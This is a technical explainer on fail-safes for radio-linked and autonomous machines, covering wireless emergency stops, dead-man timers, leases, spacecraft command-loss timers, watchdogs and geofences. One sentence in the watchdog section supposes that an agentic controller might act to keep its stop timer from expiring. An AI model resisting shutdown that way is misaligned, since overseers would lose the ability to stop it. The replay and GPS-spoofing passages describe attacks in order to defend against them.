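Beuster, Cammin and colleagues (2024), in *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop*, describe a portable button that treats its radio link as a black channel. Each frame contains the command, an identifier for the radio slot, a five-bit counter, a four-byte error detection code and a four-byte message authentication code. The error detection code catches random damage, but an attacker could calculate a matching one for a forged frame. The authentication code prevents such forgery because calculating it requires a secret key.

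These checks add some delay and reduce capacity. Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026) measured both effects in *Converging Safety and Security*, using a chain from a wireless sensor to a controller. Over private 5G, the safety protocol raised the average delay from 15 to 27 milliseconds because each safety message needs a request and a reply. Encryption and authentication added less than 4 milliseconds more. The checks also make frames longer, which had a greater effect on the short-range radio link. The number of devices that could share one track (a group of time slots) fell from eight to four with the safety checks, and to two with authentication.

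A black channel can make an unreliable network safe to use, but it cannot deliver a message when the link is down. If a rock wall blocks the signal before the mechanic presses the button, the press has no effect, and the truck stops only when its timer runs out.

### What the draft second edition changes

The draft's largest addition is cybersecurity, which has no clause of its own in the 2017 edition. An annex grades equipment by how well it resists jamming, how well it resists "record and replay", and how hard its signal is to identify and track.

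In a jamming attack, someone floods the radio channel with noise so that no valid frame gets through. A machine with a working dead-man timer then stops, so the usual result is lost production rather than injury. But jamming also blocks stop commands, which makes it more dangerous for a machine designed to keep moving when it loses the signal.

A replay attack can defeat the timer. The attacker records frames and resends them later, with the correct address and a matching error detection code. If the base station accepts them, recorded neutral frames could keep the timer from running out after the mechanic's transmitter stops sending, and a recorded drive command could start the machine. A counter helps, but a five-bit counter has only 32 values and soon repeats. To stop an attacker who waits for the counter to repeat, the authentication needs a value that does not repeat, such as a much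 longer counter or a new key for each connection.

The draft also extends the minimum integrity requirement to every safety-related function, such as a speed limit that the operator sets by radio. Each function must have either SIL 1 with a hardware fault tolerance of 1, or PL c in Category 3. Both options mean that the function survives any single fault. The 2017 edition already requires safety-related stops to reach SIL 1 or PL c and to survive a single fault, so for stops the draft mainly restates the requirement in the terms of the integrity standards. The draft also requires protection against unauthorised use, such as a key or an access code, which the 2017 edition requires only if the application needs it.

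The new edition is still a draft, and its text may change before publication, which the European listing gives as June 2027. The vote on the draft closed on 20 February 2026, and the German edition, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), is a draft dated December 2026. Standards like this one are voluntary, but EU law presumes that a product following a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal meets the corresponding legal requirements. A manufacturer designing a transmitter now can work to the 2017 edition, but would be unwise to ignore replay attacks until the new one appears.

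### Why the radio button cannot be the only one

A radio button is not allowed to be the only way to trigger a machine's emergency stop. One reason is that a flat battery or a blocked signal can disable the button. The machine should then stop automatically, but nobody can rely on the button to stop it.

The other reason is that people who have never used the equipment are much less likely to misunderstand a fixed button on the machine than a transmitter. Hoist Magazine describes a passer-by who notices an emergency and sees a transmitter lying beside a machine. The passer-by doesn't know whether the transmitter is switched on or which machine it controls, and may lose valuable time pressing a button that does nothing.

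ISO 13850 requires measures to prevent people from confusing active and inactive emergency stops. One option is a button that lights up only while it works. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, points out in its guidance that the light then affects safety too, because a faulty light could lead someone to press an inactive button.

A touchscreen is not acceptable as an emergency stop, wired or wireless. Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* explains that a touchscreen has no contacts for a finger to force open, and that it can lose power or have its software changed. A tablet may show a stop icon for routine stops, but the supervisor needs a physical emergency stop button next to it.

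Someone standing in the path of a large driverless truck cannot reach a wired button on its side, and a wired button at the gate may be a kilometre away. A radio emergency stop works at the distances where people are most likely to need it. Malm and colleagues call emergency stops a complementary measure, so even wired and radio stops together may not replace barriers, access control or sensors that detect people.

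### Range and delay

The choice of radio link affects how far away the button works and how long the truck must wait before treating silence as a fault. Dedicated radio links are fast but often have a short range. IO-Link Wireless, the factory system that carried the portable button's signal, has a rated range of 10 metres where several base stations work together. ForConstructionPros reports a range of up to 200 metres for a commercial emergency stop that uses long-range Bluetooth.

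Beuster and colleagues compared Wi-Fi 6 and private 5G in an office where other Wi-Fi networks were running nearby. The table gives their results with safety checks and encryption switched on. The cellular and Wi-Fi ranges are rough, and the satellite delays are calculated from the distance the signal travels.

| Link | Typical range | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated radio | 10 to 200 metres for the systems above | 1.9 ms on average, 2.9 ms at most (IO-Link Wireless) |
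| Wi-Fi 6 | Tens of metres indoors, more in the open | 5.5 ms on average, 77 ms at most |
| Private 5G | Hundreds of metres to a few kilometres per mast | 31 ms on average, 59 ms at most |
| Low-orbit satellite | Wherever the sky is visible and the service operates | At least 4 ms one way, usually tens of milliseconds |
| Geostationary satellite | About a third of the Earth, with a clear view of the satellite | At least 240 ms one way |

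Beuster and colleagues prefer private 5G for safety messages because its worst-case delay was shorter, although Wi-Fi was faster on average. A shorter worst-case delay allows a tighter timer without unnecessary stops, which matters if the timer has to react within a tenth of a second. With a half-second timer, both networks left ample room in these tests. However, each test covered only 10,000 cycles, which is less than 17 minutes of traffic at 10 messages a second, and the team has yet to try the system under heavy load. The stronger argument for private 5G may be that its operator has a licensed frequency, while anyone can set up another Wi-Fi network on the same channel.

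Moving between base stations can interrupt the signal for longer than ordinary delay does. Beuster and colleagues tested their portable button with adjustable attenuators, which imitated a person walking out of range. A lost connection took about 0.48 seconds to restore with a good signal. With the weakest usable signal, it took 2.9 seconds on average and up to 5.9. Switching base stations took roughly a tenth of a second longer than a simple reconnection, even with a good signal. A machine set to stop after half a second without a signal would therefore usually stop when the mechanic walked from one base station's range into the next. The team suggests fitting the button with two radios so that it can connect to the new base station before leaving the old one.

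Satellites can reach a tractor or truck far from any mast, but not a machine in a tunnel. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a request and its reply take at least 0.48 seconds to cross between ground and orbit four times. That leaves 0.02 seconds of a half-second limit for all the equipment along the way. The link can still carry a supervisor's order to end the day's work, or renew a lease that lasts minutes, but a person standing near the machine needs a local radio.

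## Setting the timer that stops a silent machine

The dead-man timer takes its name from the railways. Around 1900, electric trams and trains made it practical for one person to drive alone, so a driver who collapsed could leave the train running with nobody in control. Builders fitted a handle or pedal that the driver had to hold down, and letting go cut the power and applied the brakes. But an unconscious driver can still hold the pedal down, as investigators concluded had happened near Waterfall, in New South Wales, in January 2003. The driver had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs kept the pedal in place. The train left the track on a curve, and seven people died.

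Many railways also use a vigilance device, which sounds an alarm at intervals and brakes the train if the driver does not respond within a few seconds. A heartbeat does a similar job over a radio link. The designer has to choose the timeout, which is how long the machine's timer runs before it triggers the fallback. Shortening the timeout reduces how far the machine travels after losing contact, but makes it more likely to stop for brief dropouts that endanger nobody.

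### How far the machine travels in silence

For a machine that brakes and holds, the overrun is the distance it covers between receiving its last valid heartbeat and coming to a standstill:

d = v(T + t) + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, T is the timeout, t is the brake lag (the time the brakes take to start working after the timer runs out) and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance covered at full speed, and the second is the braking distance.

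Take a truck travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a timeout of 2 seconds, a brake lag of 1 second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared:

- The truck travels at full speed for 3 seconds, which is 41.7 metres.
- It then needs 48.2 metres to brake.
- The overrun is about 90 metres.

With a timeout of 0.5 seconds, the truck covers 20.8 metres before it starts to brake, and the overrun falls to about 69 metres. Shortening the timeout further achieves little, because even a timeout of zero would leave an overrun of 62 metres.

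The slope can affect the overrun more than the timer does. On a 10% downhill ramp, gravity cancels about 1 metre per second squared of the braking, so the overrun with the 2-second timeout grows from 90 to about 136 metres.

A person may also be walking towards the truck. Malm and colleagues use a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second to calculate safe distances. On level ground, the truck with the 2-second timeout takes almost 10 seconds to stop after its last heartbeat, and a person could walk 16 metres in that time. The clear distance should therefore be about 106 metres, plus a margin for errors in the truck's position.

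Some standards fix the timeout. Malm and colleagues cite a European crane standard that allows communication to drop out for at most half a second, the same limit as for radio emergency stops. For an autonomous machine that can navigate and detect obstacles, a risk assessment sets the limit, based on how well the machine does both and recognises forbidden zones, and on whether the area is empty or contains traffic or people. Even a machine that does all of this reliably must stop once the limit has passed.

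### How often the timer stops the machine for nothing

Suppose the supervisor's station sends 10 heartbeats a second, the link loses 5% of them, and each loss is independent of the others. If the truck stops after three missed heartbeats in a row, the expected number of needless stops per hour is:

N(1 − p)pᵏ

N is the number of heartbeats per hour, p is the chance of losing one, and k is the number of misses that triggers a stop. Each gap begins after a heartbeat that arrived, so the factor (1 − p) ensures that the formula counts each gap only once. With N = 36,000, p = 0.05 and k = 3, the result is 4.3 stops an hour. If each restart takes five minutes, the truck loses about a quarter of its working time.

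Raising the limit to five missed heartbeats cuts needless stops by a factor of 400, to one in 94 hours of driving. The truck waits another 0.2 seconds, which adds less than 3 metres to its overrun. A fleet of 20 such trucks would still have one needless stop about every five hours.

Real losses come in bursts, because whatever blocked one heartbeat, such as a rock wall or a switch between base stations, is usually still blocking the signal a tenth of a second later. This is why a machine might need a timeout of 2 seconds, even though a shorter one would be enough on the figures above.

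If the average loss stays at 5% but each lost heartbeat has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the link has 900 gaps an hour. A quarter of them last at least three heartbeats and a sixteenth last at least five, so a limit of five causes 56 needless stops an hour instead of one every 94 hours.

| Missed heartbeats before stopping | Timeout | Overrun at 50 km/h | Needless stops, independent losses | Needless stops, losses in bursts |
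|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 s | 66 m | 4.3 an hour | 225 an hour |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 69 m | 1 in 94 hours | 56 an hour |
| 10 | 1 s | 76 m | Practically none | 1.8 an hour |
| 20 | 2 s | 90 m | Practically none | 1 in 24 days |

Even the last column may be too optimistic. In this model, gaps quickly become rarer as they get longer, but a wall can block the signal for ten seconds every time the truck passes it. The average loss rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing a timeout. It is better to drive the actual routes for some weeks, record how long each gap lasts, and count the stops each possible timeout would have caused.

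Better coverage can allow a shorter timeout. Ding and colleagues set a time limit of at most 192 milliseconds for safety messages to their humanoid robot. They could set it that low partly because the robot stayed within range of a single Wi-Fi access point. They expect a robot that moves between access points to need a longer limit. They have not yet measured how often the timer stops the robot needlessly.

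Needless stops cause problems too. Malm and colleagues point out that the stop triggered by a missed time limit is usually harder than an ordinary one, so a limit that is too tight can wear out the machine. On a public road, each needless stop also surprises the driver behind.

### Leases

A tractor that works out of coverage all day cannot depend on ten heartbeats a second. Its operator can instead give it a lease and renew the lease whenever there is a connection.

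*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for computers that share files. A central server stores the files, and each workstation keeps copies of those it is using. Before changing a file, the server must get approval from every workstation that relies on a copy. If one has crashed or lost its connection, the server could wait forever for its reply.

Under a lease, a workstation may use its copy of a file only for a fixed term, such as 10 seconds, unless it renews the lease. If the workstation does not respond, the server waits for the term to end before changing the file. By then the workstation has stopped using the old copy, even if it never received notice of the change.

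A mine could manage a ramp in the same way. Suppose the control room gives a driverless truck 10-minute leases on the ramp, and a mechanic needs to work there. If the link is up, the control room tells the truck to stop and give up its lease, and the mechanic starts once the truck confirms. If the truck does not answer, the control room stops renewing the lease, waits for the last one to run out, allows time for braking, and then lets the mechanic in.

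The control room can conclude that the truck has stopped without receiving any message from it. This holds whether the network lost the stop command, lost the confirmation or failed entirely. It depends on the truck's timer and brakes working, and on the truck staying stopped until someone grants a new lease. A lease cannot stop the truck before the lease expires. If a person steps onto the ramp one minute into a ten-minute lease and the link is down, the truck can keep driving for nine more minutes unless its own sensors stop it.

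For files that many workstations use, Gray and Cheriton suggest that the server regularly broadcast a lease renewal to all the workstations. To change a file, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for the lease to expire. A mine could renew the leases of a whole fleet this way and let one truck's lease expire by leaving it out, without having to reach that truck.

A longer lease needs fewer messages but makes the control room wait longer. Gray and Cheriton calculated that leases cut renewal traffic to 1/(1 + Rt) of the traffic when the workstation checks with the server at every use, where R is the number of times per second the workstation reads a file and t is the length of the lease in seconds. At the 0.864 reads per second they measured, a 10-second lease cuts the traffic to about 10%. A 30-second lease cuts it to about 4%, but the server may have to wait three times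 as long for a workstation that does not respond.

For the truck, a 10-minute lease needs at least six renewals an hour and a 30-minute lease at least two. The longer lease saves four short messages an hour, which hardly justifies keeping a mechanic waiting an extra 20 minutes. It may be the better choice on an expensive satellite link or for a tractor in an empty field.

The truck should renew its lease well before it expires. If it renews a 10-minute lease every minute, it always has at least nine minutes left when the link fails, so short dropouts never stop it. The drawback is that when the truck goes silent, the control room nearly always has to wait almost the full ten minutes for the lease to expire.

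### Why a lease needs a reliable clock

A lease depends on the clocks that measure it, and Gray and Cheriton explain that the dangerous errors are a slow clock at the lease holder and a fast clock at the computer that granted the lease. Either error may lead the control room to treat the lease as ended while the truck is still using it. The opposite errors make the truck stop too early, which wastes time but endangers nobody.

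The two clocks need not show the same time of day. It is enough to know the most that each can drift, because the control room can then grant the lease as a duration. Engineers state drift in parts per million. A clock that is off by 50 parts per million gains or loses about 4 seconds in 24 hours:

86,400 s × 50/1,000,000 = 4.3 s

If the truck's clock is slow by that much and the control room's is fast by the same amount, the errors add up to 8.6 seconds. The truck also needs about 8 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, including brake lag. After granting a 24-hour lease, the control room should therefore wait at least 24 hours and 17 seconds by its own clock before treating the ramp as clear. For a 30-day lease, the clock errors alone could add up to more than four minutes.

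A delayed message can cause a much larger error than clock drift. If a renewal spends ten minutes in a network queue and the truck starts counting when the message arrives, the truck will drive ten minutes too long. To avoid this, the truck can count from when it asked for the renewal. The control room cannot have granted the lease before then, so, ignoring clock drift, the lease always ends on the truck's timer before it ends on the control room's.

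A control room computer that crashes may lose its record of the leases it granted. Gray and Cheriton's simplest remedy is for the computer to store only the longest term it has granted and, after restarting, to wait that long before treating the old leases as expired. The truck should start up without a lease. If it began a new one each time its computer restarted, repeated crashes could keep the truck running indefinitely.

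### Spacecraft that seek contact

When a spacecraft has received no signal from Earth for days, its timer starts a search for contact instead of switching the spacecraft off, because nobody can go out and switch it on again.

Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the command-loss timer that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) builds into many of its missions. The timer usually counts down from several days, and any command from Earth resets it. If it reaches zero, the software treats the spacecraft as unable to receive commands and tries to repair the link.

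On Cassini, which orbited Saturn, the command-loss response began by turning off everything inessential, pointing the main antenna at the Sun and putting the radio into a known configuration. The spacecraft then waited 15 hours for controllers to try to reach it. If no command arrived, it switched to spare radio parts one group at a time, pausing five to seven hours after each change. Finally it switched to its other main computer and started again. Morgan notes that JPL designs other fault responses to end after a limited number of steps, so that a false alarm cannot keep them running forever. The command-loss response repeats until a command gets through.

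The two Voyager probes can continue their mission even if controllers never reach them again. Controllers normally send each probe a command every week to reset its timer, according to NASA. If the timer runs out, the probe tries its spare receiving equipment up to four times. Two weeks after the first attempt, it begins a stored programme of observations and transmissions, which it follows until it stops working. For a probe that cannot hurt anyone, continuing to send data is better than waiting without transmitting.

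These automatic repairs have both caused and fixed problems. On 6 April 1978, Voyager 2 automatically switched to its backup receiver, which had a damaged part. Controllers switched it back, but the main receiver failed soon afterwards, and nobody could command the probe. Seven days later, its software switched to the backup again. That receiver could pick up signals only within about 100 hertz of a frequency that shifted with temperature, compared with about 100 kilohertz for a healthy one. Controllers were still able to use it to keep control of the mission. NASA notes that a mistake on the ground can also set off the timer.

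A timer that nobody can change may become a problem when the mission changes. NASA's twin STEREO spacecraft, which observe the Sun, each had an adjustable software timer and a fixed hardware timer of 72.3 hours. Ossing, Wilson and colleagues explain in *STEREO Superior Solar Conjunction Mission Phase* that the fixed value suited the first weeks after launch, when a spacecraft might need new manoeuvres every few days to avoid hitting the Earth. Eight years later, the spacecraft were about to pass behind the Sun. STEREO Ahead would be out of contact for three and a half months, during which its hardware timer would reset it 35 times. Each reset would reboot the computers and turn off the instruments and the star tracker, which the spacecraft used to keep its orientation. Neither spacecraft had had such a reset in flight.

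The team prepared new commands to run after each reset and tested them on both spacecraft. For the test on STEREO Behind, controllers sent nothing for three days. The timer ran out and reset the spacecraft at 17:50 Universal Time on 1 October 2014, as NASA (2014) had expected, but the team then lost contact. Ossing and colleagues later found that if an unexpected fault left the transmitter's amplifier off, nothing on board would turn it on again, so they gave STEREO Ahead a command to do so. NASA picked up a signal from STEREO Behind after 22 months without contact, but never returned the spacecraft to service.

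Without a timer, a spacecraft with a failed receiver might never try its spare, so the loss does not show that the timer was a bad idea. But a fallback that shuts down and restarts most of the machine is itself risky, and triggering it needlessly can do far more harm than wasting time.

### How timers fail

A heartbeat is meant to show that something is working, but it can keep arriving after that thing has failed. Suppose a supervisor's screen freezes for a minute. If a separate background program sends the heartbeats, the truck continues to receive them and drives on, although nobody can see what it is doing. The program keeps the truck moving just as the weight of the driver's legs kept the train moving at Waterfall.

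To prevent this, the designer can make each heartbeat depend on the parts that must work, so that the station sends one only if it has just refreshed the picture and read the state of the stop button. These heartbeats still would not show that the supervisor was awake. If the fallback should also cover a supervisor who has fallen ill or left the room, the station has to prompt the supervisor to respond now and then, as a vigilance device does.

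Whether an automatic heartbeat is acceptable depends on what the timer is for. NASA (2014) recorded that STEREO's controllers reset a 60-hour timer with "no-op" commands, which have no other effect. When solar interference got worse, Ossing and colleagues had their automated system send 10 and later 30 test commands at the start of each contact, so that at least one would get through. This was reasonable because the timer was there to detect a broken command link, and any command that arrived proved that the link worked. A script that renewed a haul truck's lease overnight would also prove that the link worked, but it would defeat the lease's purpose if the lease was meant to ensure that a person still wanted the truck to run.

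A related fault can occur inside the machine. Many computers have a watchdog timer, a counter that restarts the computer or triggers the fallback unless the software resets it regularly. If the steering program freezes but a small routine elsewhere keeps resetting the counter, the watchdog never acts. A better design resets the counter only after every essential program has reported finishing new work. Some watchdogs treat an early reset as a fault, because a program stuck in a loop may send resets too fast.

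The watchdog should run on separate hardware with its own clock, where the software it guards cannot alter it. On Ding and colleagues' humanoid, the program that watched for missing safety messages ran on the same ordinary computer as the balancing software, so a single crash could have disabled both. Separation matters even more if the software is an agent that can reason about being stopped, because it may have a motive to keep the timer from expiring.

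Software updates can bring back an old fault. NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) describes a spacecraft upload that omitted a patch for a defective countdown timer. Designers also need to check what happens long after the machine has stopped, because a timer can end a safe state as well as start one. On one BHP ore train, the brakes released after 60 minutes.

People can also make a working timer less safe by changing its setting. Suppose a mine plans its clear distances around a timeout of 0.5 seconds and an overrun of 69 metres. The trucks keep stopping at one bend with poor coverage, and a technician under pressure to restore production raises the timeout to 5 seconds. The stops cease and output recovers, but the overrun grows to about 132 metres. Nobody notices, because the difference appears only when a truck loses its link and someone is in its way.

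A mine can make this harder by requiring the same approval for a new timeout as for a new speed limit, and by having the software recalculate the overrun before it accepts the change. The mine should also record every needless stop, so that staff can ask for a better radio mast at the bend before they try to lengthen the timeout. If the mine does need a longer timeout, it can slow the trucks down. A truck travelling at 42 km/h with a 2-second timeout stops within 69 metres. With a 5-second timeout, it would have to slow to about 30 km/h to stop within the same distance.

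## Setting limits the machine enforces on itself

A timer limits how long a machine keeps going without contact, but not where it goes. At 12 km/h, a tractor on a 30-minute lease can travel 6 kilometres before the lease runs out, far enough to leave its field and reach a road. Its operator can keep it in the field with a geofence, a self-limit on position defined by a boundary on a map. Like any self-limit, a geofence works without a link, but it needs an accurate position and an accurate map.

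### How a geofence works

The computer on the machine repeats four steps, usually several times a second:

1. It estimates the machine's position, typically from satellite signals combined with motion sensors.
2. It compares that position with the boundary, a polygon stored as a list of corner points.
3. It predicts where the machine would come to rest if it began to stop now.
4. It responds if the predicted stopping point is too close to the boundary.

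The computer can check whether the machine is inside the polygon by drawing an imaginary line outwards from the machine's position and counting the edges it crosses. An odd number means the machine is inside. A fast machine could still cut across the corner of a forbidden zone between two readings. The aircraft monitor in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) catches this by checking whether the path from the last position to the current one crosses an edge. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) extends the method to estimate the time left before a breach. That version ran in the ground station and alerted a remote pilot, so it needed a working link, unlike a geofence on board.

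Safeguard, a prototype that NASA built for small drones, surrounds each forbidden zone with three lines, as Young, Dill and colleagues describe in *SAFEGUARD*. The hard line is the edge of the zone, which the drone must never cross. The termination line is further out, at the greatest distance the drone could travel after its motors lose power. The warning line is further out still, where the autopilot can try to turn the drone away. Both outer lines move as the drone's speed changes.

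For example, a drone 30 metres up takes about 2.5 seconds to fall to the ground if its motors stop. Ignoring air resistance and wind, it travels 5 metres forward in that time if it was flying at 2 metres per second, or 20 metres at 8 metres per second. The termination line must be at least that far from the hard line. If the operator sets the warning distance at 1.5 times the termination distance, the faster drone triggers its warning 30 metres from the hard line.

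Young and colleagues flew an eight-rotor drone at 8 metres per second along a route that led into a forbidden zone above a road junction. At the warning line, the drone stopped and backed away. It then tried the route twice more, and Safeguard turned it back each time. It flew more slowly on those attempts, so the warnings came closer to the zone.

### Working out the margin

For a vehicle that brakes, the margin between the place where it must start to stop and the hard line is:

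m = e + vt + v²/2a

Here e is the position error. The other two terms give the overrun, as for the dead-man timer, except that t is now the whole delay from the position reading until the brakes take hold.

Take a tractor travelling at 12 km/h, or 3.33 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared:

- It covers 1.7 metres during the delay.
- It needs another 2.8 metres to brake.
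- With centimetre-level positioning, the margin is about 4.5 metres.
- With a position error of 3 metres, the margin is about 7.5 metres.

The formula applies to the point whose position the tractor measures, often an antenna on the cab roof, so the operator must add the implement's reach beyond that point. A sprayer boom that extends 9 metres to the side raises the two margins to 13.5 and 16.5 metres.

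| Speed | Margin with centimetre-level positioning | Margin with a 3-metre error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 km/h | 0.6 m | 3.6 m |
| 6 km/h | 1.5 m | 4.5 m |
| 12 km/h | 4.5 m | 7.5 m |
| 24 km/h | 14.5 m | 17.5 m |

A tractor can therefore work close to the edge of a field if it slows down as it approaches. Slowing down can also make up for less accurate positioning. If the tractor loses its satellite correction signal and its position error grows to 3 metres, it can keep its 4.5-metre margin by halving its speed to 6 km/h.

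Aviation regulators count more sources of error. Traficom, the Finnish regulator, tells drone operators to allow for errors in positioning, route-keeping and the map, as well as delays. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, based on German guidance, adds these distances together. Suppose a drone flying at 10 metres per second has a satellite positioning error of 3 metres, a route-keeping error of 3 metres and a map error of 1 metre. It travels 10 metres during a one-second reaction time and 5 more while braking at a tilt of 45 degrees, which brings the total to 22 metres.

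A simulation that leaves out position error gives a misleadingly precise result. In *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026), a simulated drone slowed and descended through a one-kilometre warning zone and landed exactly on the boundary, whatever its starting speed. A real drone with a 3-metre position error could land 3 metres beyond the boundary.

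### Limits on speed, time and energy

Operators can also limit a machine's speed, running time and energy use. The machine can still enforce most of these limits when it cannot determine its position.

| Limit on | What the machine measures | Does it hold without satellite positioning? |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Satellite signals, or distance and heading since the last known point | Only until the accumulated error uses up the margin |
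| Speed | Wheel rotation, or often satellite signals on a drone | Yes on wheels that grip, less reliably in the air |
| Time | Its own clock | Yes |
| Energy | Battery charge or fuel | Yes, if the threshold is fixed |
| Depth | Water pressure | Yes |

A speed limit and a time limit together also restrict how far a machine can go. If a tractor is moving at 3 km/h when it loses its position and may continue for only 10 seconds, it stops within 9 metres, whichever way it turns.

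An energy limit has to leave enough charge for the fallback. Suppose a drone is 2.4 kilometres from home, flies at 8 metres per second and uses 4% of its battery each minute. In still air, it needs five minutes and 20% of the battery to get back. A headwind of 4 metres per second doubles both figures. A rule such as "turn back when there is just enough charge to get home" therefore depends on knowing the drone's position and the wind. Landing whenever the battery falls to 25% requires neither, but the drone may come down somewhere unsuitable.

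### When the position is wrong

When someone jams the satellite signals, the receiver usually reports that it has no position, so the machine can start its fallback. Spoofing, in which an attacker transmits false signals, is more dangerous because it produces a believable but wrong position. A tractor could then cross the boundary while its computer places it in the middle of the field.

Comparing the satellite position with other sensors makes spoofing harder. The monitor in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* flags sudden jumps in speed and correction data older than 135 seconds. An attacker can avoid a jump by shifting the false position slowly, say by 0.2 metres per second, which puts it 12 metres off after a minute. The tractor has driven 200 metres by then, and wheel and heading sensors accurate to within a few metres over that distance would reveal the difference.

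Buildings, trees and pit walls can block satellite signals or reflect them. A reflected signal travels further than a direct one, so it can shift the estimated position by metres while the receiver still reports a fix. Young and colleagues gave Safeguard a second way to find its position in such places, using a network of small radio transmitters on the ground.

Satellite signals do not reach machines underground or deep under water, so a machine there may have to work out its position from its own movement since the last known point. Errors in this estimate build up, which engineers call drift. If a vehicle's wheel sensors are wrong by 1%, the error reaches 10 metres after a kilometre. If the margin allows for 3 metres of error, the vehicle needs to correct its position at least every 300 metres, for example from a marker on the tunnel wall. A heading error of one degree adds 17 metres of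 sideways error per kilometre.

Drift is worse for a machine that relies only on accelerometers, because it has to turn acceleration into speed and then speed into distance. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts its position estimate off by 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five.

### When the map does not match the ground

An autonomous machine can have a perfect position fix and still be somewhere dangerous. *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, incident report 226 from the Western Australian regulator WorkSafe WA, describes such a case. During a night shift at an open-pit mine, a control room operator directed an autonomous truck to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator. The intersection and loop were in the control system, but no sign or marking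 on the ground showed them to people driving other vehicles.

The driver of an oncoming water cart did not know that the truck was about to turn, and tried too late to get out of its way. The truck detected the cart in its path but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The collision caused minor injuries to the driver and significant damage to the truck.

A geofence would not have prevented this, because the truck was on a road the control system allowed it to use. A truck at that speed needs about 42 metres to stop, with a brake lag of one second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The water cart had a display for following the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. WorkSafe WA also blamed inadequate procedures for changing roads in the control system. A mine could make the system keep a new road closed until someone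 on site confirms that its signs and markings are in place.

Maps also go out of date, so a machine that can enforce a boundary without a link still needs a link to learn that the boundary has changed. In 2017 a drone collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter near New York, in an area with temporary flight restrictions. The drone's pilot relied on an app for airspace warnings, but AOPA, an American pilots' association, reported that his tablet had no mobile connection and could not receive current data. The manufacturer had also temporarily switched off the warnings to fix faults, according to HeraldNet's *Drone’s ease piercing of NY ‘no-fly’ zone underscores risks*.

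### Planning software and separate hardware

The simplest geofence is a rule that prevents the planning software from planning a route across the boundary. The rule is easy to implement and prevents most mistakes, but it has no effect if the software crashes while the motors are running or if the steering stops following the plan.

When Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues wrote *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, the geofences on most commercial drones shared sensors, a processor and an operating system with the autopilot, so a single fault could disable both. Dill and colleagues cite an MQ-8 Fire Scout, a US Navy drone helicopter, that stopped responding to commands during a test in August 2010 and entered protected airspace around Washington.

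Safeguard runs on a separate unit with its own satellite receiver, motion sensors and altimeter. It sends its warning signal to the autopilot and its termination signal to a different mechanism, such as a relay that cuts power to the motors. Young and colleagues tested this by making the autopilot ignore all commands, including the warning, and fly on towards the forbidden zone. At the termination line, Safeguard triggered a landing, and the drone stayed out of the zone. The team used a landing to avoid wrecking the drone, so the flight did not test whether cutting the motors would also have kept it out.

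A separate unit can be much simpler than the autopilot, which makes it easier to check. NASA's team proved many of Safeguard's boundary functions mathematically correct, assuming exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so the team also compared the code with the proven version at 200 points for each of 500 polygons. Where the two disagreed about whether a point was inside, the team checked that the point lay very close to an edge. These proofs and tests can't detect a correctly stored boundary that someone drew in the wrong place.

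The same arrangement can limit a controller whose behaviour is hard to predict. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes research aircraft that a neural network flies within set limits. If an aircraft exceeds a limit, a separate monitor transfers control from the network to a safety pilot. A machine out of contact has no safety pilot, so its monitor has to trigger a fallback that works without the neural network.

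On a tractor, a separate controller could hold a relay closed to let the tractor drive and open it at the boundary. The controller should have its own position receiver, but a jammer could still block both receivers if they use the same satellites. To guard against this, the controller can also open the relay when it has had no reliable position for a set time.

Separate hardware can do harm if it acts wrongly. Dill and colleagues note that cutting a drone's power may be acceptable over an empty field, but flights near people may also need a parachute. Wind can also carry a falling drone past the hard line, so Young and colleagues suggest forbidding take-off when the wind is too strong.

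Enforcement from outside the machine still depends partly on the machine. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* describes a ground station that jams a drone's control link when an onboard tracker shows the drone near the boundary. In trials within 50 metres, the jamming cut the link 95% of the time. The drone's own fallback then determines what it does, and a drone following a stored route may continue along it.

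### Who may lift a limit

A machine sometimes needs to cross its boundary, as when a tractor has to leave its field to escape a fire. The operator has to decide who can lift the limit, and how quickly. The Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker, faced this question with the geofences it had built into its drones since 2013. The geofences kept the drones out of certain areas, such as those around airports, unless DJI lifted the restriction.

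DJI replaced these no-fly zones in the United States with "Enhanced Warning Zones" from 13 January 2025 (DJI, 2025). Pilots now see an alert, but the drone no longer stops them from entering. The company extended the change to its remaining markets from November 2025, according to DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025).

The strongest argument for the change was that the limits blocked people doing legitimate work. A pilot could get instant approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and then have to wait for DJI to review the same flight by hand. DJI said this delayed public safety agencies doing lifesaving work, and that its zones did not always match the FAA's. Wayne Baker, who works with emergency services for the company, described a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when there was no time to get permission. DroneXL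 (2025) reported that DJI had no documented case of a death caused by such a delay. Agencies could also do some of the paperwork in advance. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, from the state of Colorado, offers a template letter asking DJI to unlock all of an agency's drones.

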